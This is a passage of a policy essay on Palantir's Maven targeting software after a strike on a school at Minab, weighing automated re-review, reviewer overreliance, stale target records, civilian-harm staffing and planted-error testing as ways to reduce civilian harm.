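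Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity.

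Automated re-review is well suited to catching this kind of error, because the school had a website and appeared in public listings. One anonymous source told Bloomberg that the new functions had already found some anomalies. But nobody has published how many they found, how many were real errors or how many errors they missed. An enemy could also list a barracks as a school on a public map, so a person should investigate any mismatch before deciding whether to remove the target.

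Re-review could even make things worse if people relax because of it. Suppose a new program catches 60 percent of the 50 wrong proposals in the earlier example, leaving 20. If the reviewer still catches 80 percent of those, only four get through. If the reviewer starts to trust the program and catches only 20 percent, 16 get through, more than the ten that the careful reviewer let through alone. The program would have to catch 75 percent of the errors to make up for the lost attention. A military that installs such a tool should therefore measure how well people and software do together.

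Maven also can't correct the authoritative database. If an analyst corrects an error in Maven but nobody changes the original entry, the same false label can reappear in the next war plan. Connecting the databases would address the failure that hid the 2019 note and would help whether or not the military used AI.

Each record should show the date of the newest image someone examined, so that readers can see how old the evidence is. A "last reviewed" date could have made the Minab entry look current, because staff reviewed it several times. CNN's account suggests that a warning alone isn't enough, since commanders can dismiss it. The software could instead keep an expired record off the strike list until someone checks a new image or a named officer accepts the risk in writing. Central Command has reportedly strengthened its rules for refreshing planned targets, but it has not published them.

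Because civilian-harm staff ask a different question, who lives or works at the site, they are more likely than another targeting officer to catch errors that everyone else has missed. At 15 minutes per target, the one remaining specialist at Central Command would have needed 250 hours, or more than 31 eight-hour days, to review 1,000 targets. The former team of ten would have needed about three days. Officials told Bloomberg that a review could have reduced the risk, which is plausible, but there is no measured comparison of strikes with and without one.

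Test cases with planted errors would supply some of the missing measurements. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags to see whether screeners notice. A targeting headquarters could plant known mistakes in an exercise, such as a clinic with an outdated military label, and count how many its staff catch with and without the software. If they caught 40 out of 50, the true catch rate would probably lie between about 67 and 89 percent. Planted cases would also keep errors from becoming so rare that reviewers stopped expecting them. They would be dangerous on a live target list unless engineers made it impossible for a planted case to reach a weapon.

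Experimental evidence supports slowing people down. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to make choices about food with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw its advice, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than adding explanations to the advice did, although participants disliked the most effective ones. The result may not carry over to targeting, because the task was choosing healthier ingredients and Holbrook's drone pilots mostly gave in to the robot even after answering first. An air force could make better use of a reviewer's first answer by recording it and sending any disagreement with the software to someone else.

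Deliberate delays suit planned strikes better than air defence. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon special counsel, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets differs from having to respond to an attack without time to plan, especially when a country chose to launch the operation.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". The American military's standard check is the third stage of its damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered this stage for Minab, and that Central Command had restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers while it was still launching strikes on Iran. An American official replied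 that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time, but one of Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead.
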